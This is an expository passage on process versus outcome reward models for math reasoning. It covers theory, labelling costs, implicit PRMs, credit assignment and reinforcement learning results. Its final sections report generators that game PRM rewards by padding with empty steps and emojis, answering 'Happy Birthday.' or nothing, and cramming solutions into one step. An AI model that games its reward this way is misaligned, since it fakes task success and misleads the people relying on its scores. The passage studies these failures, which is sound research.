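*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a learner loses only a limited amount by having one label per solution instead of one per step. The setting is offline reinforcement learning, where a learner uses a fixed set of recorded attempts to find a better policy, meaning a better way of choosing each step. The data contains a reward for each of the *H* steps under process supervision, but only the sum of those rewards under outcome supervision.

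Their method recovers the missing step rewards by least squares. From a class $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions, the learner chooses the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. It then fills in a reward at every step and runs an algorithm designed for process supervision. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the estimate based on the recovered rewards. With *n* recorded attempts, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

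$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor.

*C* measures how well the data covers the policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the data does. Suppose a task has 20 choices between two options, the recorded attempts choose at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. If a state records only which choice comes next, *C* is 2. The ratio for the whole sequence of choices is $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues prove that the smaller number is enough for outcome supervision, which earlier reasoning suggested would depend on the larger one.

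The result is less reassuring for language models. A model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so the natural state is the entire partial solution. The last state and action then make up the whole solution, so *C* is as large as the ratio for whole sequences. Outcome supervision still needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision, because both depend on *C*, but both may need an enormous amount.

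Polynomial factors can matter too. To keep the bound fixed as *H* grows, *n* has to grow in proportion to $H^3$, which is a factor of 1,000 when a task goes from 10 steps to 100. This is an upper bound, and the real requirement may be much smaller. But the bound is loose enough to allow the gap that Lightman and colleagues measured, so their experiment doesn't contradict the theorem. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such gap probably comes from the algorithms in use, not from a fundamental shortage of information.

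The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the recovered rewards show where an error is. One mistake can ruin the whole answer, so correctness is not naturally a sum over steps. We can write it as one by putting the entire reward on the last step, but then the step rewards don't show where the error is. A policy's expected total reward can still be accurate. Jia and colleagues also prove that, for learners that can sample continuations, a step's advantage (the amount by which the step changes a policy's expected reward) can serve as an optimal process reward.

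*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examines how much better a verifier can be built from a fixed number of labelled solutions with step labels than with final answers. One of its examples is a legal assistant that reasons in 12 steps. As a rough calculation, suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and any error makes the verdict wrong. An outcome label then carries 0.86 bits of information on average, while the position of the first error carries 3.4 bits, about four times as much. With 20 steps, the figures are 0.53 and 4.1 bits, about eight times as much. Bits don't translate directly into accuracy, but they show why the location of the error becomes more valuable as solutions get longer, provided the labels are right.

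### A small scorer against a strong PRM

In 2026, Liang and colleagues compared their small hidden-state scorer, trained on 10,000 automatically checked solutions, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong PRM from the comparisons of aggregation rules. Each method weighted the votes of the same 64 solutions per problem, and the team averaged four runs:

| Generator and test | Majority voting | Weighted by PRM | Weighted by small scorer |
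|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 68.1% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3), AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3), HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3), GPQA-Diamond | 67.1% | 66.4% | 68.5% |

The small scorer won all six comparisons. Its largest leads, about four points on HMMT, amount to little more than one problem out of 30 in each run, but one method would be unlikely to win all six by chance if the methods were equally good.

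The result shows that a small scorer fitted to its generator can be a better choice than a strong off-the-shelf PRM, but not that outcome labels are better than step labels in general. The small scorer was trained on solutions from the same generator whose solutions it later scored, including solutions to earlier HMMT problems. The PRM came from an older generation of models, and the reasoning it scored was far longer than the solutions common when it was trained. It also didn't have access to the generator's hidden states. And both methods combine step scores, since the small scorer averages predictions made at the end of each step.

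### What each kind of scorer costs

Outcome labels cost almost nothing when a program can check the final answer, but human step labels are expensive. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 of them on about 101,600 solutions, and kept about 800,000 after removing quality-control items and steps that labellers couldn't judge. Each labeller first had to complete 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75%. In the small-scale experiments, choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made the data about 2.6 times as efficient, which reduces the labelling cost but doesn't eliminate it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that the training itself took only about 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining.

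The difference in labelling effort between outcome labels and step labels shrinks for problems without a checkable answer. A person deciding whether a proof is right must look for a mistake anyway, and Lightman and colleagues point out that finding the first one also provides the step labels.

*Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) notes that a PRM trained on labels generated by a model needs no more human labelling than an ORM. But producing rollout labels can take a lot of computation. Suppose a solution has *n* steps of equal length and a model writes eight completions after every step but the last. The completions average half the length of the solution, so labelling generates about 4(*n* − 1) times as much text as the solution contains. That is 36 times as much for a 10-step solution and 396 times as much for a 100-step one, whereas an ORM needs only the original solution.

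Once trained, an ORM and a PRM of the same size cost the same to run, because each reads the solution once. Critiques are what make scoring expensive. Lee and colleagues measured these times on MMLU-Pro, with ten critiques per solution for the generative models:

| Scorer | Seconds per solution | What it reveals about an error |
|---|---:|---|
| ORM | 0.0005 | Only that the solution is probably wrong |
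| PRM | 0.0005 | The first step with a low score |
| Generative ORM | 0.0571 | A written explanation, with no training label for the location |
| Generative PRM | 0.0306 | A verdict on each step up to the first error |

The generative ORM takes 114 times as long as the ordinary one, but it can work with fewer samples. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it reached 67.6% by choosing among eight samples, while the ordinary ORM reached 64.9% with 16. Which one needs less compute overall depends on how long the solutions are, since generating eight more long solutions may take more compute than critiquing eight.

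An ORM that makes predictions throughout a solution gives more information than the table suggests. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses a drop in such a model's score from one step to the next to flag a possible error. But the score drops when success becomes less likely, which can also happen at a correct step that leads into a difficult calculation. A teacher who wants to show a student the first false statement therefore needs a scorer trained to find it.

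## Can step scores be learned from outcome labels alone?

Step scores can be learned only partly from outcome labels alone. A model trained on outcome labels can learn step scores that work about as well for choosing among answers as scores learned from step labels. But it is usually worse at finding the first error in a solution, because many different sets of step scores fit the same outcome labels.

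### Training through the aggregation rule

The simplest method builds an answer score from step scores and trains it on outcome labels. A model scores each step, a fixed rule combines the scores, and a cross-entropy loss compares the result with the outcome label. The steps don't need their own labels, because backpropagation passes the error in the combined score back to each step score.

With the product rule, the answer score is $P=\prod p_i$, where $p_i=\sigma(w_i)$ and $w_i$ is the logit of step *i*. A right solution costs −log *P*, which is the sum of the terms −log $p_i$, so

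$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_i}=-(1-p_i).$$

Training raises every logit, just as if each step had a label of 1. A wrong solution costs −log(1 − *P*). Since $\partial P/\partial w_i=P(1-p_i)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w_i}=\frac{P(1-p_i)}{1-P},$$

and training lowers every logit. With the minimum rule, only the lowest-scoring step affects the loss, so only its logit moves. The table shows the gradients for three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, whose product is 0.405. A positive gradient means that training lowers the score.

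| Step score | Product, label 1 | Product, label 0 | Minimum, label 1 | Minimum, label 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | −0.100 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.500 | 0.340 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | −0.100 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |

When the label is 0, the product rule assigns 71% of the blame to the weakest step, the middle one. This follows Bayes' rule. If the steps are right or wrong independently, learning that at least one is wrong lowers the chance that the middle step is right from 0.50 to (0.5 − 0.405)/0.595 = 0.16. The step's gradient of 0.340 is the size of this drop.

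In a long solution, a label of 0 provides little evidence about any one step, so each step gets only a weak training signal. With 20 steps each scored 0.9, a label of 0 gives each step a gradient of only 0.014, compared with −0.1 for a label of 1.

### What the outcome label leaves open

In solution B of the bakery problem, step 2 counts 10 rolls sold instead of 30, and step 3 correctly subtracts 10 from 48. Step scores of 1, 0.01 and 1 correctly give the low score to step 2. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.01 wrongly give it to the subtraction, but they have the same product and therefore the same loss. The model can only learn the difference from other solutions. Correct subtractions also appear in right solutions, where training raises their scores, so a model that scores similar steps alike will tend to give the low score to step 2.

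The model can also give every step except the last a score of 1 and predict correctness only at the last step, where it has the final answer as input. It is then an ordinary ORM whose earlier step scores are useless, but its loss can be as low as that of a model that finds every error.

Early in training, the model can also learn to give a low score to a correct step instead of the faulty one. Suppose the correct step starts at 0.5 and the faulty one at 0.9. The first wrong solution pushes the correct step's score down five times as hard as the faulty step's, and the gap between them grows. Once the correct step's score has fallen to 0.02, a three-step solution whose other steps are at 0.9 has a loss of only 0.016. The gradient on the faulty step is then 0.002, so its score barely changes. Right solutions that contain a similar correct step can reverse the mistake, but only if the training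 data has enough of them. The minimum rule makes this worse because the faulty step gets no gradient until it has the lowest score.

False positives add a further problem. When two errors cancel and the label is 1, training raises the scores of both faulty steps.

### Implicit process reward models

An implicit PRM gets its step scores from two language models. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of the same model and train only one of them. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that the trained copy gives to a solution *y*, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the probability under the untrained reference copy. The solution's logit is

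$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where β is a constant, set to 0.05 in these experiments. Cross-entropy compares σ(*r*) with the outcome label. A language model's probability for a text is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the reward for a step is the part of the sum that comes from the step's tokens. Equivalently, it is the running total after the step minus the running total before it.

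This is the sum-of-logits rule applied to tokens. The gradient with respect to each term in the sum is σ(*r*) minus the label, which is the same for every token in a solution. Any differences between steps therefore have to come from what the network learns across many solutions.

The running total $q_t$ has an exact interpretation. Suppose the reference model finishes a partial solution in every possible way. The average ratio of the two models' probabilities for the completed text is

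$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\Big|\,y_{\le t}\right]=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})},$$

because the probabilities that $\pi_\theta$ gives to all continuations add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\right].$$

This is an exponential average that favors the best continuations, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as the expected outcome reward. With β = 0.05, a continuation whose reward is 0.1 higher counts 7.4 times as much. The average lies between the mean reward, which soft rollout labels estimate, and the highest reward, which hard ones estimate. The formula holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it doesn't show that the running total predicts correctness. Whether the total does so depends on how well *r* fits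 the labels.

The construction also limits calibration. If the reference model solves a problem 45% of the time, the right solutions have a total probability of 0.45 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and at most 1 under $\pi_\theta$, so their ratio averages at most 2.2. Their average logit can't exceed 0.05 × log 2.2 = 0.04, which corresponds to a score of 0.51. Wrong solutions can score far lower, so the ranking can still be good, but σ(*r*) can't be a calibrated probability across everything the reference model might write.

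Yuan and colleagues trained implicit PRMs on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They tested best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 on MATH-500 with three generators, using the lowest step reward as the answer score:

| Scorer | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One random sample | 39.1% |
| Log-probability from the untrained model | 45.8% |
| PRM trained on rollout labels | 47.8% |
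| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 48.4% |
| Implicit PRM, pairwise loss | 50.4% |

The cross-entropy version took 38.8 times less compute to develop than the rollout-trained PRM, which used the same problems and solutions. But the untrained model already provided most of the improvement over a random sample, and cross-entropy training on outcome labels added only 2.6 points.

The cross-entropy version did worse than majority voting when its scores alone were used to choose answers, but it was the best version when its scores weighted the votes. Further training on step labels brought no gain. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because their labels came from noisy rollouts and their training method may not have been the best.

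Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the step rewards are unreliable because training controls only their total. They instead apply the loss at every token, dividing the running total by the number of tokens so far and comparing the result with the outcome label, much as OpenAI's 2021 verifier did with an ordinary logit. They also add a margin that pushes the scores of right and wrong solutions further apart, so the scores are not strictly calibrated probabilities.

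With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this change raised the average ProcessBench score for finding the first error from 25.4 to 39.1, but raised best-of-N accuracy only from 26.3% to 28.1%. The original implicit PRM was therefore much worse at locating errors than at ranking answers.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit PRM" more broadly, for methods that infer step rewards without step labels. It includes, for example, *FreePRM* (2025), which derives provisional step labels from whether the final answer is right.

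### Weighting the weakest link

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, try to assign blame to faulty steps. Their model estimates $x_t$, the probability that the solution contains an error by the end of step *t*, which is one minus a prefix score. A solution is unsound if any prefix contains an error, so taking the maximum $x_t$ seems the natural rule.

This attempt to learn step scores from outcome labels alone failed in practice. The model's error probabilities stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply, and its ability to locate errors improved at first and then collapsed. The final prefix contains the whole solution, so the model could predict the outcome label from that prefix alone, and it became an outcome reward model (ORM).

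Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced the maximum with a weighted average:

$$\hat x=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\omega_t x_t,\qquad \omega_t=\frac{e^{x_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\alpha}}.$$

The method is called learnable credit assignment because the weights depend on the model's own predictions. The temperature α controls how unequal the weights are. A value near zero gives the maximum, and a very large value gives the plain mean.

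Suppose a three-step solution goes wrong at step 2, so the correct values of $x_t$ are 0, 1 and 1. The table compares the loss with two incorrect answers, at a temperature of 0.2:

| Error probabilities | Loss with maximum | Loss with weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.003 |
| 0, 0, 1 (error noticed too late) | 0 | 0.013 |
| 1, 1, 1 (error reported too early) | 0 | 0 |

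With the weighted average, the loss is slightly lower if the model marks the error as soon as it occurs, and lower still if it marks the error too early. Only right solutions with the same first step counteract this, because marking an error in them raises their loss.

The paper proves that only the true labels minimize the expected loss if the temperature is low enough and no set of correct prefixes appears too much more often in wrong solutions than in right ones. The second condition fails when the generator produces a correct opening to a problem it never solves.

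The main experiments used a temperature of 1, where the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest. This weighting is closer to a plain mean than to a weakest-link rule. In the three-step example, the model can lower its loss by scoring the correct first step as partly wrong once wrong solutions that share that step outnumber right ones by about 12 to 1.

The weights can also reinforce an early mistake. For example, a wrong solution might have three steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, with a temperature of 0.2. Raising the middle probability increases $\hat x$ directly and also gives that step more weight, so the derivative is 1.12. For the other two steps, the derivative is −0.06, so training would lower their error probabilities even if one of them contains the error. Jia, Fang and colleagues avoid this by holding the weights fixed when they compute the gradient. The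 derivatives are then 0.79 for the middle step and 0.11 for the others. In a controlled comparison, this raised the average ProcessBench score from 62.5 to 64.3.

### Results with final-answer labels

For their main tests, Jia, Fang and colleagues used the Math-Shepherd solutions, but discarded the rollout labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. They compared their method with an implicit PRM and with several methods that use rollouts. PQM, one of these, learns to rank the steps of a solution by value. The best-of-N column averages results for 8, 32 and 64 samples from three generators on MATH-500:

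| Method | ProcessBench, 3B Llama | ProcessBench, 7B Qwen | Best-of-N accuracy, 7B Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learnable credit assignment | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| SCAN | 25.9 | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| Majority voting | – | – | 50.2% |

Learnable credit assignment had the highest averages and needed no rollouts. Some of the best-of-N differences may come from the aggregation rules, since the team used the product for learnable credit assignment, SCAN and Math-Shepherd, and the minimum for PQM and the implicit PRM. The ProcessBench results also relied on a few step labels, because the team used one of the benchmark's four subsets to choose the temperature and the cutoffs for PQM and the implicit PRM.

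The ProcessBench scores are still low. The 7-billion-parameter model recognized 92% of the correct solutions to grade-school problems but found the first error in only 51% of the faulty ones. It found 11% of first errors on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset. PQM scored higher on both harder subsets.

A further experiment suggests that one label per solution can be enough if the label records whether the solution is sound. Jia, Fang and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and labelled each by whether people had found an error anywhere in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on these labels scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to the score of the same model trained on the step labels. Labels of this kind are still expensive, because people have to check each solution for errors.

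The method also tolerated some false positives. When the team replaced 20% of the sound solutions with faulty ones still labeled positive, the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. False positives alone therefore probably don't explain why the models trained on final answers scored so much lower. The two experiments also used different base models, solutions and temperatures.

On solutions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, learnable credit assignment scored 46.0 at finding the first error, 3.4 points below a PRM trained on step labels. Here too, each solution's label recorded whether any step was wrong.

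### Letting a later step repair an error

The product rule can't represent recovery from a mistake. Suppose a solution contains the error 4 × 12 = 46, and a later step corrects it to 48. If the incorrect step scores 0.1, the product can't rise above 0.1.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow recovery by predicting two probabilities at each step. The break probability $b_t$ is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was valid so far. The repair probability $c_t$ is the chance that it resolves an existing error. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, then

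$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-b_t)+(1-g_{t-1})c_t,\qquad g_0=1.$$

If the first step has a break probability of 0.9, $g_1$ is 0.1. If the correction has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, $g_2$ is 0.095 + 0.72 = 0.815. Setting every repair probability to zero gives back the product rule.

Step labels train $g_t$ at the steps that have them, and outcome labels train the final $g_T$. The bakery solution has two cancelling errors, so its label of 1 wrongly teaches the model that some step repaired the reasoning. Such cases should be less common here because the outcome labels came from AceMath's training data, where a reward model had helped select high-confidence examples.

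The outcome label has little influence on early steps. Each step back multiplies its effect by $1-b_t-c_t$, a factor whose median in the trained model was 0.092. If every step had this value, less than 1% of the effect would remain two steps before the end. Even so, when Gan and colleagues stopped the outcome loss from training earlier steps, the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 61.8. The factor may have been larger earlier in training, and for some steps it is much larger than the median.

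### Do these models locate errors or only rank answers?

Gan and colleagues tested both abilities. Most of their models started from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with step labels from a fifth of PRM800K, outcome labels from AceMath, or both. Best-of-N accuracy is the average over six generators and 8 to 128 samples on MATH-500, using the score at the final step:

| Model | Training labels | Best-of-N accuracy | ProcessBench |
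|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PRM | Steps | 69.1% | 56.6 |
| Value model | Outcomes | 73.9% | 37.6 |
| Conditional reward model | Steps | 72.1% | – |
| Conditional reward model | Both | 73.4% | 46.3 |
| State propagation | Steps | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| State propagation | Outcomes | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| State propagation | Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts checked by a judge model | 74.1% | 70.5 |

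The conditional reward model is the closest test of training through a product. For each step, it estimates the chance that the first error occurs there, then multiplies the chances that it doesn't. For solutions with only an outcome label, its loss is −log *P* or −log(1 − *P*), as in the derivation above. Adding outcome labels raised its accuracy by 1.3 points. State propagation scored another point higher, though the conditional model did better with two of the six generators.

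A model can be good at ranking answers but poor at locating errors. The clearest example is the value model, which learns to predict the outcome label at every step. Its best-of-N accuracy was only half a point below the top result, but its ProcessBench score was the lowest in the table. That score was low partly because correct steps on a hard problem can have low values, and the test treats low scores as errors.

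Ranking also doesn't require the low score to fall on the step with the error, because the product of the step scores is equally low wherever it falls. A model can therefore reject solution B by giving a low score to a correct step and still return the right answer. To locate the error, it has to give the low score to the step that contains it.

A scorer trained only on outcome labels can locate some errors. State propagation, which was trained this way, scored 56.2 on ProcessBench, almost the same as an ordinary PRM trained on human step labels. Some of this ability probably comes from the language model that the scorer starts from. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without any correctness labels, and it averaged 48 on ProcessBench, higher than the 40 that learnable credit assignment reached with final-answer labels. Their PRM started from a larger 14-billion-parameter model, which averaged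 37 without this training.

Step labels helped most with locating errors. Adding them to outcome labels raised state propagation's ProcessBench score by 9.6 points but its best-of-N accuracy by only 0.2. A developer who only needs to choose among answers might therefore skip step labels.

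## How do these scores behave as rewards in reinforcement learning?

A reward model that chooses well among sampled answers can still make a generator worse when it supplies the training reward. Best-of-N picks from solutions the generator already writes, while reinforcement learning changes what it writes. A kind of solution that the reward model overrates can therefore go from one sample in a thousand to most of them. The damage also depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into credit for individual steps.

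### Why rare errors become common

Developers usually maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting generator. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of solution *y*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for its probability under the starting generator, and β for the strength of the penalty. With the usual penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best possible generator is

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

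Suppose half of the samples are right and get an ORM score of 0.90, while one in 1,000 is wrong but gets 0.99. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of these overrated solutions, relative to right ones, by $e^{0.09/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, this factor is 2.5, and overrated solutions stay below 1% of the output. With β = 0.01, it is about 8,100, and they make up 94%. Two of the projects described below used β = 0.001, although real training stops well short of the optimum.

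A program that checks final answers gives the same reward to every solution with a correct answer, even if the reasoning is unsound. At the optimum, the share of correct-answer solutions with unsound reasoning is therefore the same as before training. An ORM that scores those unsound solutions lower would reduce that share.

### DeepMind's expert iteration

The 2022 experiments by Uesato and colleagues fit this prediction. They used expert iteration, repeated rounds of filtering and fine-tuning. One version kept solutions with right final answers, and another kept the solution with the highest ORM score out of 96. A third used the PRM to choose each step from 96 candidates before continuing.

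The generator started either from a model prompted with five worked examples ("few-shot") or from one fine-tuned on human-written solutions. In the table, a reward model weighted the votes of 96 samples, except in the last column, where the generator answered once. The PRM weighted the votes for the PRM-trained generator, and an ORM did so for the others.

| Start | Training selected by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step | Wrong when answering once |
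|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Few-shot | Final answer | 16.6% | 12.4% | 36.4% |
| Few-shot | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Fine-tuned | Final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuned | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Fine-tuned | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% | 34.4% |

From the few-shot start, training against the ORM more than halved the share of right answers with faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the ORM's agreement with the step labels. But the annotators often disagreed, and if a step counts as faulty only when both object, the ORM's rate is the higher one, at 2.6% against 2.1%. The ORM version was also more selective, keeping one solution per problem while the final-answer version kept every solution with a right answer.

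Generators trained with ORM and PRM rewards differed by 0.2 points in final-answer accuracy, or about three of the 1,319 test problems. When each generator answered only once, the ORM-trained one scored 3.2 points higher.

Uesato and colleagues didn't report that the generator learned to exploit either reward model, but their design gave it little chance to. Training lasted at most five rounds, and in each the generator imitated solutions or steps written by its previous version. PRM training also treated each step as a separate episode, so each step was rewarded only for its own score and the generator couldn't accumulate reward by adding steps.

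### Why adding step scores rewards padding

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with all the reward that follows it. If $r_i$ is the reward for step *i*, the return from step *t* of an *n*-step solution is

$$G_t=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i,$$

where the discount factor γ is at most 1. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, typically an average return, and makes a step more likely if its return is above the baseline.

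This works badly when the rewards are ordinary step scores between 0 and 1. Take bakery solution A with three steps scored 0.95, and solution B with scores of 0.98, 0.07 and 0.10. Then add ten lines to each that restate known facts, and suppose the PRM scores every such line 0.95. With γ = 1, the totals are:

| Solution | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---:|---:|
| A, correct | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| A with ten extra lines | 12.35 | 0.95 |
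| B, wrong | 1.15 | 0.07 |
| B with ten extra lines | 10.65 | 0.07 |

Summing the step scores gives the padded wrong solution almost four times the reward of the short correct one. Padding doesn't change the minimum, because adding a good step can't raise it.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this in training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems with a reward for right answers, then added learned scores to that reward. Their PRM learned from rollout labels. The table shows accuracy on MATH:

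| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Answer check | 30.58% |
| Answer check + ORM | 30.57% |
| Answer check + sum of PRM scores | 11.16% |
| Answer check + PRM with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer check + PRM with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer check + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The 11.16% comes from the first pass through the data, because later passes were worse. The generator had learned to write many short, empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave some of these steps low scores, such as 0.12 and 0.20, but the return was the sum of the step scores, so even low positive scores increased it. In one example, the return reached 146.42.

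Clip and Delta are two ways to keep the total bounded. Clip replaces a score *p* with $\min(p-\eta,0)$, where η is a threshold, so an extra step can never raise the total. With η = 0.9, a step scored 0.95 gets 0 and a step scored 0.12 gets −0.78. Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Summing these differences cancels the later scores, so each step's return contains only its own score plus the reward for the final answer. The last step gets no process reward, since the answer check already covers it.

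More familiar remedies didn't work as well. In tests on artificially padded solutions, either a fixed penalty per step or normalization by length could still favour repetition. Standardizing the PRM's scores only delayed the decline, and accuracy fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five.

The ORM neither helped nor hurt, and Gao and colleagues suggest this is because the answer check already supplied the same information more accurately. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's result, because Uesato and colleagues replaced the answer check with the ORM's score and saw the largest benefit in the soundness of the steps, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure.

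### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum. Their method, PURE, finds the worst step *w* and sets the return to

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n)&\text{if }t\le w\\0&\text{if }t>w.\end{cases}$$

Steps before the lowest-scoring one share the blame because they led the generator to it. Later steps get no credit because they don't change the minimum step score.

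Suppose a solution has two planning steps, a wrong calculation, and a step that follows correctly from the wrong result. PURE's PRM gives negative rewards to steps it considers wrong. With invented rewards and γ = 1:

| Step | Reward | Return, sum | Return, minimum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Plan | 0.9 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 2. Plan | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 3. Wrong calculation | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4. Follow-up | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

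The sum-form returns average 1.1. With that as the baseline, training makes both planning steps more likely and both calculation steps less likely. The generator can therefore increase its reward by planning and never calculating, as Cheng and colleagues describe. Under the minimum, the return is negative for every step up to the error, which penalizes two correct steps, as a reward of 0 for a wrong final answer would.

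PURE doesn't need a new training algorithm. It reweights the rewards and adds them as usual:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

As the temperature *T* approaches zero, all the weight goes to the step with the lowest reward, and the sum approaches the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used *T* = 0.1, which gives a sum close to the minimum when one step is clearly wrong but not when the rewards are similar. For example, one step at 0.8 and ten at 0.9 give 0.88 instead of 0.80. Padding a solution with higher-scoring steps can therefore hide a slightly low reward, but the sum is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the highest single reward.

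### What happened in the PURE runs

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared an answer check on every problem, PRM rewards alone, and PRM rewards with an answer check on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests:

| Generator | Untrained | Answer check | PRM | PRM + 10% answer checks |
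|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as the answer check, and the runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. With the sum instead of the minimum, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had answer checks. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%.

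The mixed reward's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of it comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. Without that test, the lead over the answer check shrinks from 5.0 points to 0.6, although it is still about 3.5 points for the other two generators. Cheng and colleagues also report results for the best saved version from each run, which hides any later decline.

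Results also depend on which generators are trained. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even with random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models don't. An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a reward was good. The collapse under summation is more informative, because the minimum-form runs used the same PRM and generators.

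*Stop Summation* blames summation itself, but Gao and colleagues kept the sum and trained stably once they had bounded it. The cause seems to be that the model can accumulate unlimited positive reward, which developers can prevent in several ways.

### Failures that the minimum doesn't prevent

When the PRM supplied the only rewards, using the minimum delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, the PRM's reward rose sharply at step 270 while the share of right answers fell. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied only on the PRM. The generator had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing.

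Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right and can't detect that nothing will follow. What the PRM estimates is also a problem, because a reply that makes no claims contains no false step. Its minimum step score is therefore high, and the product of its scores would be high too. An ideal ORM would give the reply 0 because it doesn't contain the right answer, though a real ORM might misjudge text so unlike its training data. Best-of-N hardly ever exposes this flaw, because an ordinary generator doesn't answer a mathematics problem with irrelevant text such as birthday wishes.

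The baseline caused another failure. The team subtracted the average reward per step from every step, so solutions with more steps lost more in total. If the average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses 0.1. The generator learned to put its whole solution into one step, so the PRM had no separate steps to compare. Subtracting the baseline per token fixed this.

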